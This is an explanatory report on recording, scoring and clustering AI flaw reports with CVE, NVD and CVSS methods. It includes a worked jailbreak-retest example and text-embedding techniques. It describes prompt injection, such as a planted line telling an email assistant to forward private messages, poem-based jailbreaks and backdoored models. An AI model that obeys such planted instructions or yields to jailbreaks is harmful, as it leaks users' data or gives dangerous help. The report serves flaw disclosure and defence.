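# Grouping, classifying and scoring written reports of AI flaws with methods built for software vulnerabilities

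## How software vulnerabilities are recorded, and what counts as an AI flaw

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to read data, alter it or stop the program from working. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE) has kept a public list of them. Each entry, called a CVE record, has a short description, the names of the affected products and a unique identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies these records into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds labels for the kind of mistake, the severity and the product versions at risk. Because the descriptions are short English texts with expert labels, they make good training material, and researchers have used them to build text models that group the records, predict the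 labels and estimate the severity scores.

People now report faults in AI systems, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions when the user asks in verse, and several public databases collect these reports. They need the same sorting as reports of software vulnerabilities. But a fault in a model's behaviour often isn't tied to a particular software version, and the input that triggers it may work on one attempt and fail on the next four.

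### From a report to a CVE record

An invented example shows how a vulnerability is usually recorded. A researcher tests PhotoShelf, a program for putting photo albums on the web, and finds that its search box puts whatever the user types directly into a database query. Anyone with an ordinary account can type database code into the box and retrieve every other user's email address and password. Programmers call this mistake SQL injection.

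The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor with a proof of concept, which is the exact text to type into the box. If the vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers, it handles the request itself. Otherwise the researcher goes to another CNA or to MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the CVE program. The CNA has to decide whether a vulnerability exists and whether there is more than one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) state that two problems should get separate identifiers if the vendor can fix each without the other, and that a CNA that is unsure should assign only one. Products that share vulnerable code share an identifier.

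The CNA then assigns a number, such as CVE-1900-1234 (the program reserves the prefix CVE-1900- for made-up examples), and writes the record. The record must name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, describe the problem in English prose and link to a public source that supports the account. It doesn't have to include a severity score. The rules recommend also naming the fixed versions and taking the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a hierarchical list of the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities, in which SQL injection is CWE-89. For PhotoShelf, the description might read, "SQL injection in the search page of PhotoShelf before 2.4.1 allows logged-in users to read the user database." Most text models for CVE records take only a sentence or two like this as input.

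The vendor supplies the patch, version 2.4.1. The CVE program takes no part in fixing vulnerabilities, and a CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

The NVD usually has the new record within an hour. It then puts the records it chooses to work on through a process it calls enrichment, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes. An analyst reads the linked sources and searches the web for more, then picks a CWE type from a shortened list. If nobody has yet scored the severity, the analyst does so. The analyst also writes a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions, so that a company's software can check whether the company runs any of them. A second team member reviews the work before publication.

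### The eight questions behind a severity score

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams. Version 3.1 is built around eight base metrics, each a multiple-choice question about the vulnerability.

| Base metric | Question | Possible answers | PhotoShelf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
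| Attack Vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low (no: the attacker can expect repeatable success), High | Low |
| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker have beforehand? | None, Low, High | Low |
| User Interaction | Must some other person do something, such as open a file? | None, Required | None |
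| Scope | Can the damage reach parts of the system under a different security authority? | Unchanged, Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information gets out? | None, Low, High | High |
| Integrity | How far can the attacker alter data? | None, Low, High | None |
| Availability | How far can the attacker shut the component down? | None, Low, High | None |

Analysts write the answers as a string, the CVSS vector. PhotoShelf's is AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. A fixed formula turns the vector into a base score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to a severity level. For version 3.1, NIST lists Low as 0.1 to 3.9, Medium as 4.0 to 6.9, High as 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical as 9.0 and above. CVSS also has metrics for things that change over time, such as whether working attack code is in circulation, and for things that differ between users, but publishers typically give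 only the base metrics.

PhotoShelf scores 6.5, which is Medium. If the attacker needed no account, the score would be 7.5, which is High. So the severity level depends on the word "logged-in" in the description, and a text model that is given only the description will miss the account requirement if the writer leaves that word out.

### What changed in April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record in the NVD (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

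The NVD now gives priority to records of three groups of vulnerabilities. The first group is those that attackers are known to have used, as listed in a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The second is those in software used within the federal government, and the third is those in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, such as programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data. All other records still appear in the database, with the status "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". A record for PhotoShelf would probably have this status. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, which NIST will do as resources allow. NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it stopped routinely giving its own severity score to records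 that arrive with one from the CNA.

A record that NIST adds nothing to may still have a CWE type and a vector supplied by the CNA. But many different organisations now do the labelling, and no second scorer routinely checks their work. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) points out that different organisations can score the same vulnerability differently, that NVD analysts also disagree about vectors, and that the NVD revises its labels after publication. A model trained on those labels therefore learns to match fallible human judgement.

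The volume has since grown much faster than NIST assumed in its announcement. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cited counts from the tracking site CVE.ICU of 97,664 CVE records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November and 48,150 for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 for 2026 the day before, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. NIST wants more of the work automated. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST published 30 questions in August on how the NVD should change and use AI, with answers due by 13 October. Dixit and colleagues treat enrichment as the task of predicting the CWE type, the eight CVSS answers and the score from the description alone.

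### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

People who collect reports about AI use the broader term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI systems, defines a flaw in nearly the same terms as the second half of the CVE definition, but the violated policy may concern safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system. This definition includes problems that involve no attacker and those that have not yet hurt anyone.

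In the same paper, an incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper gives "vulnerability" the same core meaning as "hazard", but safety engineers use "hazard" while software security people use "vulnerability". The CVE definition of a vulnerability is narrower because it requires a product and a security consequence.

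Suppose an AI assistant for email can be tricked into forwarding private messages. This weakness is both a flaw and a hazard from the day the assistant goes on sale. If the assistant forwards a client's contract to a stranger, that is an incident. Ten researchers may each write a flaw report about the same weakness, and that weakness may cause fifty incidents, so a database that mixes flaw reports with incident reports contains several kinds of duplicate.

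Organisations differ in the kinds of report they accept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. They classed the forms that Anthropic and Google offer to security researchers as covering only vulnerabilities, and one of OpenAI's two forms as covering safety incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Rules like these limit which reports end up in a given database.

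### A code bug, a prompt injection and a jailbreak

"AI vulnerability" can mean at least three quite different things, and CVE's methods fit them unequally.

Some AI flaws are ordinary code bugs in AI software. Developers share trained models as files, and some file formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers. A library that opens such a file unsafely will run any instructions an attacker has put in it. The bug is in specific lines of code in certain versions of the library, the attack works every time, and a new release fixes the bug. This type of mistake is listed as CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data), and the CNA rules forbid refusing a CVE identifier merely because the technology is AI.

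Prompt injection is an attack on an application built around a language model. For example, an email assistant might read a user's inbox to summarise it, and an attacker might send a message containing the line "forward the last ten messages to this address". The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, and it sometimes follows the attacker's instruction. Private data then leaks out of a named product, so the CVE definition fits reasonably well, though the details fit less well. The attack may succeed on three attempts in ten. The vendor could fix it by making the assistant ask before it forwards anything. Alternatively, the company that trained the model could make the attack rarer through further training, in which case the assistant's version number might never change.

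A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer's policy forbids, such as the dangerous instructions requested in verse. It doesn't expose private data, alter files or take the service down. Under the CNA rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rules also exclude getting past a detector, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. A safety filter closely resembles a detector, though the rules do not classify it as one. One can still argue that jailbreaks should count, because the definition includes implicit security policies and a CNA that cannot decide is supposed to err on the side of assigning an identifier. Even then, counting them would be awkward, because some jailbreaks work on models from several developers. CVE gives one identifier to products that share vulnerable code and recommends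 separate ones for products that do not, so a single poem that works on five companies' models could get five records.

The CVE list mostly leaves out jailbreaks. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*, a review of the 2025 records, reports that AI-related CVEs rose from 168 to 330 in a year, but warns that CVE data does not capture jailbreaking or the extraction of training data. A text model trained on CVE records has therefore learned from many descriptions of code bugs in AI software but few, if any, of jailbreaks.

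### Embedding, clustering and classification

To compare two reports, a computer must first represent them as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the PhotoShelf description becomes (0.9, 0.1), and a record about another program, "login form passes unchecked text to the database", becomes (0.8, 0.2). A report that a chatbot gives weapon instructions when asked in verse becomes (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between the two database bugs is about 0.14, and between PhotoShelf and the chatbot about 1.13. The two database descriptions share few words, so a method that only counts words would detect much less of their similarity.

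Clustering groups items by closeness, without labels given in advance. Suppose a fourth report, "model ignores its safety rules if the request is a poem", sits at (0.2, 0.8). A common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of group centres, assigns each report to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats until nothing changes. With two centres, it should put the database bugs in one group and the poem reports in the other. It doesn't name the groups, so a person has to read the reports and decide what each group has in common. It also produces as many groups as the user requests, so with three centres it would split one of those pairs for no good reason.

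In classification, a model trains on examples that people have labelled, then assigns each new item a label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on thousands of CVE descriptions and their CWE types will learn that "SQL" and "query" go with CWE-89, and that "script" and "browser" tend to go with CWE-79, cross-site scripting. It should label the PhotoShelf description correctly. A standard classifier will also assign the chatbot report a CWE type, whichever scores highest, because its list has no entry for "none of these".

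It is not yet clear which of these tools still work when a record describes how a model behaves. Clustering needs no labels, so anyone can run it on jailbreak reports today, but the groups may reflect the reporters' wording or the model's name more than the flaw itself. A classifier needs a list of labels that suits AI flaws and enough labelled reports to learn from. To produce a CVSS score, an analyst has to answer eight questions about the flaw, which is possible for the photo album's search box but may not be for the poem.

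## Writing an AI flaw record without a version number or a fixed exploit

The record for PhotoShelf depends on four stable facts: which versions have the bug, an input that triggers it every time, a patch that removes it and a vendor responsible for it. A report that a chatbot gives weapon instructions if the user asks in verse may lack all four.

Without a version number or a fixed exploit, a report can easily shrink to a sentence such as "the model ignored its safety rules". A program can turn that sentence into an embedding and cluster it with similar reports, but clustering can't recover details the reporter left out, so readers still can't tell which model was tested or whether the flaw still exists.

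### Replacing the version, the exploit, the patch and the vendor

| Software report | Where it fails for a model flaw | What to write instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected version | The company can change a hosted model without changing its name | Model name, snapshot or test dates, access route, mode, settings |
| Proof of concept | The same input works on some attempts and fails on others | Prompt set, rule for counting a success, number of trials, success rate |
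| Patch | Further training may make the behaviour rarer without ending it | A dated retest with the same prompts and settings |
| Vendor | The model and the application may come from different companies, and one prompt may work on several developers' models | Every company involved, and a separate result for each model tested |

The version number is usually the first field missing from an AI flaw record. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that companies run most consumer models as hosted services, where users can't see a version number and nobody can reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

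A date can partly replace a version number. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, let a record identify a product by dates as well as by names and versions. The 2024 edition of the rules requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if all the affected products exist only as hosted services. Some developers offer snapshots, which are copies of a model that stay the same under a dated name. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 has its release date, 5 September, in its name. If there is no snapshot, the reporter can give the dates of the first and last trials.

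The access route matters because a model may behave differently on its developer's website, through its API (the interface that other programs use) and inside another company's product, each of which may add its own hidden instructions and filters. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which Anthropic offers in several families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and which people also use through other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so running twenty trials adds little to running one.

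A proof of concept is harder to replace. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find software bugs in large numbers, requires participants to supply reproducible evidence. One successful attempt is enough to reproduce a bug like PhotoShelf's, but reproducing a model flaw means getting a similar success rate, which takes repeated attempts. If a poem works 35% of the time, a developer who tries it once will see nothing wrong in 65% of cases, and one who tries it five times will still see nothing wrong in about 12%.

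The reporter should also say how many prompts they tried. Someone who writes forty poems, tries each a few times and reports the best one will usually overstate its success rate, because its result was partly luck. Running a fresh set of trials on the chosen poem corrects this.

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether to have another CNA assign one. This works well when one company clearly owns the product. But suppose a shop's website uses another company's model and a customer jailbreaks it. The record should name both companies, because the shop can change its instructions and filters but only the developer can retrain the model.

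### Seven successes in twenty trials

Suppose a researcher tries the poem on Tern 2, an invented chatbot, and it works in 7 of 20 trials. Soon after, the company updates the model without announcing it. The researcher notices that the chatbot's style has changed and repeats the test, and the poem now works in 2 of 20 trials. A usable record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Tern 2 |
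| Snapshot or dates | No snapshot available; tested 3 March and 24 March |
| Access route | Developer's API |
| Mode and settings | Extended thinking off, temperature 1.0, no added instructions |
| Prompt set | One poem (attached), the best of 12 drafts, with fresh trials after selection |
| What counts as a success | The answer contains at least one usable step, in the opinion of two readers |
| First test | 7 of 20 trials (35%; 95% interval 18 to 57%) |
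| Retest | 2 of 20 trials (10%; 95% interval 3 to 30%) |
| Other models | Not tested |
| Status | Still present on 24 March; unclear whether less frequent |

A drop from 35% to 10% looks like most of a fix, but twenty trials pin down a rate only loosely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that behaves properly when there are few trials. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

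(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 of 20 this comes to (0.446 ± 0.230)/1.192, or about 18 to 57%. For 2 of 20 it is about 3 to 30%. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower end of the second interval at −3%, which is impossible.)

The intervals overlap, and a true rate of 25% both before and after the update would fit both results. Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap a little even when a direct comparison shows a significant difference. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly and gives a p-value of 0.13. If the update had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

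So the researcher can't yet write "fixed". Even a retest with no successes in 20 trials wouldn't justify the word, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. More trials would give stronger evidence. If the poem succeeded in 35 of 100 trials before the update and 10 of 100 after it, the intervals would be about 26 to 45% and 6 to 17%, which is good evidence that it has become less effective. "Fixed" would still be wrong, because at a true rate of 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

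Under the CVE rules, if a fix is incomplete, the CNA can treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own identifier or keep using the old one. For a model that changes every few weeks, one record with a series of dated retests seems more useful than a new identifier after each update.

### When a wrong answer counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues argue that a report about a model must be statistically valid, because everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one unwanted email through has little use. Even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the company should add some training examples. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is worth acting on. They also accept that some outputs are so bad that even one is unacceptable.

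The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal adapts the software security practice of telling the vendor first and publishing after the vendor has had time to respond. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The company would set out both in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent should include numbers where possible, such as a malware detector's promised false alarm rate. The scope lists known problems that the company doesn't plan to solve soon.

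A reporter would submit one or more sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have given. The company first checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour breaks the promises in the card. It may reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data, and the reporter may appeal to an independent panel. After the company or the panel accepts a report, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, since the problem may return in a later model.

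The panel exists because either side can mislead with statistics. A reporter might collect only the cases in which a hiring model turned women down. A company might dismiss a sound report by citing internal figures that no outsider can check, so the panel could ask to see those figures in confidence. The idea has had one large trial, at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe how participants received model cards, prepared statistically valid reports and took disputes to an independent panel. They conclude that such evaluation is feasible at scale.

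A weakness of the scheme is that companies write their own cards, so a company that promises little can have few flaws under it. Cattell and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral's card for a base model, meant for other companies to adapt, was too sparse for their process. They partly address this weakness with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it.

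The number of trials a report needs depends on what it claims. If Tern 2's card states that the model won't give weapon instructions, one trial that produces them is enough to show the statement is false. The other 19 trials measure how often this happens, and without them nobody could judge the update. A claim that a hiring model favours men, however, needs a fair sample before there is any flaw to report.

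Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a separate database of AI vulnerabilities with 15 fields per record. They would adapt many of these from CVE and NVD fields, including the identifier, description, weakness type, affected products, references and severity score. They add fields for the details of the model, the root cause and possible mitigations.

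The worked entry concerns membership inference, an attack that reveals whether particular data was in a model's training set. It gives the version as "2017", names Facebook as the model's creator and lists Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as the affected products, so the version and vendor are unclear even in an example. The sample values for status are "unresolved" and "patched". The entry describes what the attacker needs, such as repeated queries and the model's full list of confidence scores. But none of the 15 fields is for the number of trials or the success rate, so the researcher who tested Tern 2 would have to put these, the most important numbers, in the free-text description.

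Outsiders often can't fill in the root cause field. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that a reporter could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a flaw, especially in a closed system.

### What the reporting forms ask for

The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared differ widely in how much information they collect. The table below gives ranges because some questions appear only after certain answers. The last row is Longpre and colleagues' own form, FLARE-AI.

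| System | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, via the bug bounty platform HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, via the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
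| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards, previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC, a collection of AI incidents and controversies | All three | 9 | 10 |
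| OECD framework, not yet a public form | All three | 7 | 29 |
| FLARE-AI | All three | 6 | 17–30 |

Each of the four company forms takes reports only about that company's own systems, while the other forms take reports about any system. A researcher who finds that one poem jailbreaks models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI must fill in at least three forms with different questions to tell all three companies. There is little evidence that the companies share these reports with each other.

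Longer forms don't necessarily collect the information that recipients need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and where the reporter is, because laws differ between countries. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Several developers also wanted a way to identify the session so they could find the conversation in their logs. People who receive reports said they need to know whether the flaw is already public, but only the CERT and Google forms include that question.

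FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the normal process stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear and whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest path has 30 fields.

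The output is a file in JSON, a format that labels every item of data, or in JSON-LD, which also links the items to shared definitions. A program can therefore read the model's name from its own field instead of searching the prose. However, the steps to reproduce the flaw and any statistical measurements are optional. The sample file that Longpre and colleagues print gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo" with no snapshot date, though its description also names two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It gives the flaw's frequency only as "uncommon". A program that sorted reports by the structured fields alone would file this one under a single model, with almost no information about the flaw's success rate.

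The form described in the paper is also meant to let a reporter send one report to many recipients, chosen from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. When the system was released on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo and wrote that only a few organisations, which had agreed in advance, were receiving reports directly. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

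### AVID and its missing vulnerabilities

AVID, a public database run by a US non-profit, has a structure that suits uncertain evidence. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which documents one concrete occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. For example, ten reports about requests written in verse could support a single vulnerability entry.

There are four types of report. An Issue relies on one or a few examples, and an Advisory on several incidents. A Measurement includes data and a metric, and it becomes a Detection if the result is critical according to a threshold or a statistical test. The two tests of Tern 2 would count as Measurements. A reader or a program can at least use the label to judge how strong a report's evidence is, and CVE records don't need such a label.

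AVID rebuilt the database in 2026 and narrowed it to general-purpose AI, meaning language and image models and the tools and applications around them. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, counts 277 new reports. Some restate CVE records for AI software, including the AI agent OpenClaw. Others contain results of attacks on models, from Mozilla's 0DIN and from testing tools such as garak, a scanner that sends a model prepared attack prompts. Others came from companies such as Wiz and Mindgard. Because early contributors disliked the long form, AVID now also offers a tool that drafts a structured report from a web address, though it can't supply a trial count if the page doesn't give one.

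AVID currently adds only reports, not new vulnerabilities. Majumdar says this is because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID would like to work out a definition with them. That is a reasonable choice for a small database, but it makes text methods harder to test. A vulnerability entry would link reports that people consider to be about the same failure, and researchers could compare a program's groups with those links. For the new reports, somebody will have to create the links separately.

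The wording of the new reports will also make them harder to group. The first 58 of 2026 are all CVE records under AVID numbers, mostly about ordinary code bugs such as SQL injection. A long run of jailbreaks follows, with titles such as "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via 'Haiku of Love' Tactic". After that, at least 50 entries use the same sentence to describe a garak test on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with only the name of the test changed, even though the tests cover subjects as different as access keys and slurs. A program that embeds only these descriptions would probably put them all in one tight cluster, which would reflect garak's template more than any common flaw.

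### Which AI flaws can get a CVE identifier

The CNA rules are open to AI in principle. Notes from a 2024 workshop sum up the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). Deciding which behaviours count as vulnerabilities is harder, and the program's own specialists have disagreed about it. An AI working group surveyed its members on when they would assign an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025).

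By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook mainly covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group thought most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The Board was discussing whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post. *No CVE No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of one early conclusion: a prompt injection that only gets past a detector should generally not get an identifier, but one that exposes personal data can.

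Together with the current rules, this suggests roughly the following.

| Flaw | CVE identifier? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A library runs code hidden in a model file | Yes | A bug in identifiable code, with a security impact |
| An email assistant leaks messages after a prompt injection | Usually | Private data leaves a named application |
| Someone has deliberately planted a backdoor in a model | Possibly | The rules allow it for products altered to become malicious |
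| A model reveals parts of its training data | Disputed | Data leaks, but the cause may be normal behaviour of the model |
| A poem gets past a chatbot's safety training | Usually not | No effect on data or access, and safety measures are known to be imperfect |
| A model gives biased answers | No | No security impact |

Existing records fit the working group's view. One CVE record that AVID lists describes a prompt injection that lets an attacker run code through a GPT Academic plugin (CVE-2024-10954). Another on its list describes malicious documentation that leads the agent in the code editor Cursor to write files it shouldn't (CVE-2025-32018). Both records name an application whose developers can change the code.

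The entry for the poem depends on the CVE Program's rule about getting past detectors, whose wording has changed since 2024. It no longer mentions products that claim to detect a specific pattern. It now excludes getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A safety filter that fails to recognise a poem would probably fall under the exclusion, but one that skips every message longer than 10,000 characters has a specific bug and might qualify. The vendor also has a good deal of influence, because other CNAs should agree if it declares something in its own product a vulnerability.

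NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models out of the list. It proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model for an identifier to help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that the answers are almost always no. Any model that people can access without restriction is open to jailbreaks, theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or leaks of training data, so a record would only repeat what is already known. NVIDIA allows one exception, a model with a deliberate backdoor, because the altered weights are a particular file that people can track and avoid.

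NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection. In PhotoShelf, the database did what the program asked, and the mistake was in the program, which passed it unchecked text. The comparison holds for the email assistant, because its maker can require the user's approval before it sends anything. The comparison is weaker for the poem, because programmers can reliably keep a user's text separate from a database command, but a chatbot's maker has no equally reliable way to stop the model from answering a harmful request written in an unfamiliar form.

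The claim that all models are susceptible also leaves out how much they differ. If the poem works in 7 of 20 trials on Tern 2 and in none of 200 on a rival, a company choosing between the two would want to know, and the developer of Tern 2 could aim to match the rival's result.

One CNA rule bears on this disagreement. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. Each product that uses those functions insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use them, in which case all the products share one. For prompt injection, if applications can contain the model's mistakes, each email assistant that fails to do so would get a separate record, as the working group's view implies. If they can't, there would be a single record for a weakness in the underlying model. The answer may differ from one application to the next.

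### The case for a broader register

Companies' own programmes often exclude the same flaws as the CVE list. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports, concentrate on conventional security bugs and leave out bias, unfairness and misinformation. Companies commonly send content complaints elsewhere, as Google does. Anthropic's bounty for model safety, launched in 2024, was open only to invited researchers. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's programme excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. The person who finds the poem may therefore have nowhere to send it except a content complaint form, and there may be no public record of it.

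Cattell and colleagues want a register, called Common Flaws and Exposures, that would do for flaws what the CVE list does for vulnerabilities. They argue that people need to learn about many problems that involve no attacker. For example, an auditor may certify a model as unbiased, and the model may later turn out to disadvantage a group the auditor never examined. They answer the objection that the field has no agreed categories by pointing out that the CVE list began years before the standard weakness list, product names and severity scores became established in the mid-2000s. The weakness list grew out of several competing schemes, and AI is in a similar position now, with separate category lists from OWASP and ATLAS.

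The main argument against a broader register is that somebody would have to decide what goes into it. A CNA can usually check a claim about SQL injection by running the proof of concept, but checking a claim that a chatbot is politically biased requires a fair sample, a standard of fairness and a judge whom both sides accept. AVID's pause on new vulnerability entries suggests that even people who favour a broad scope find the boundary hard to draw.

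The underlying disagreement is about what an identifier is for. NVIDIA sees it as a prompt to fix something, so on that view a record of behaviour that no patch will remove is only a distraction. But an identifier also lets people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same thing, which is as necessary for the Tern 2 poem as for the PhotoShelf bug. The CVE Program's rules give some support to this second purpose. They advise an undecided CNA to assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue, and they require the program to consider changing its rules if a consensus about such issues develops.

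## Turning CVE descriptions into vectors and clusters

Two people may report the same flaw in different words. CVE records now arrive too fast for anyone to find these matches by reading them all, but a program might group similar records, and researchers can compare its groups with the experts' labels.

Early attempts used self-organising maps, which place similar descriptions near each other on a grid, and topic models, which identify words that tend to occur together. *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022) reviews several of these attempts. In *Vulnerability Clustering and other Machine Learning Applications of Semantic Vulnerability Embeddings* (2023), Stehr and Kim at SRI International, a US research institute, instead used embeddings to group about 150,000 records from 1999 to 2020. They wanted to help officials in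 the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to disclose a vulnerability it knows about or keep it secret.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Clean the text of each description.
2. Turn it into an embedding.
3. Reduce the embedding to fewer numbers.
4. Cluster the reduced embeddings.
5. Check the clusters against expert labels.

### Cleaning and embedding

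The main danger in cleaning the text is removing too much. Many text-processing programs drop common words, but "with authentication" and "without authentication" describe different vulnerabilities. Dixit and colleagues keep such words even for TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that appear in every text. Othman (2026), in *Predicting Known Vulnerabilities from Attack Descriptions Using Sentence Transformers*, removed web addresses, citations and HTML tags but did not change the grammar, because "executed by the adversary" and "executed on the adversary" mean different things.

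For the second step, Stehr and Kim used fastText, a model that represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. It learned these vectors from Common Crawl, a copy of a large part of the web. It also learns from pieces of words, so it can produce a sensible vector for a misspelt word or an unfamiliar file name. They scaled each word's vector to length one and averaged the vectors of all the relevant words in a description.

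Averaging is fast and needs no labels, but it ignores word order. "A user reads files of an administrator" and "an administrator reads files of a user" get the same vector, though only the first sounds like a vulnerability.

A sentence transformer takes word order into account. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through layers that adjust each token's vector according to the tokens around it. It then combines these vectors into one for the whole text. This takes more computing power than averaging, though the amount varies widely. The 14 models that Othman compared range from 43 MB to more than 9 GB, and their vectors have between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Othman also mentions an input limit of 384 tokens. CVE descriptions stay well below this limit, but a long report with a pasted conversation might exceed it.

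Programs usually compare two such vectors, p and q, by cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not their lengths:

cosine similarity = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

With the two-number embeddings from the earlier example, the cosine similarity is 0.99 for the two database bugs and 0.22 for PhotoShelf and the chatbot.

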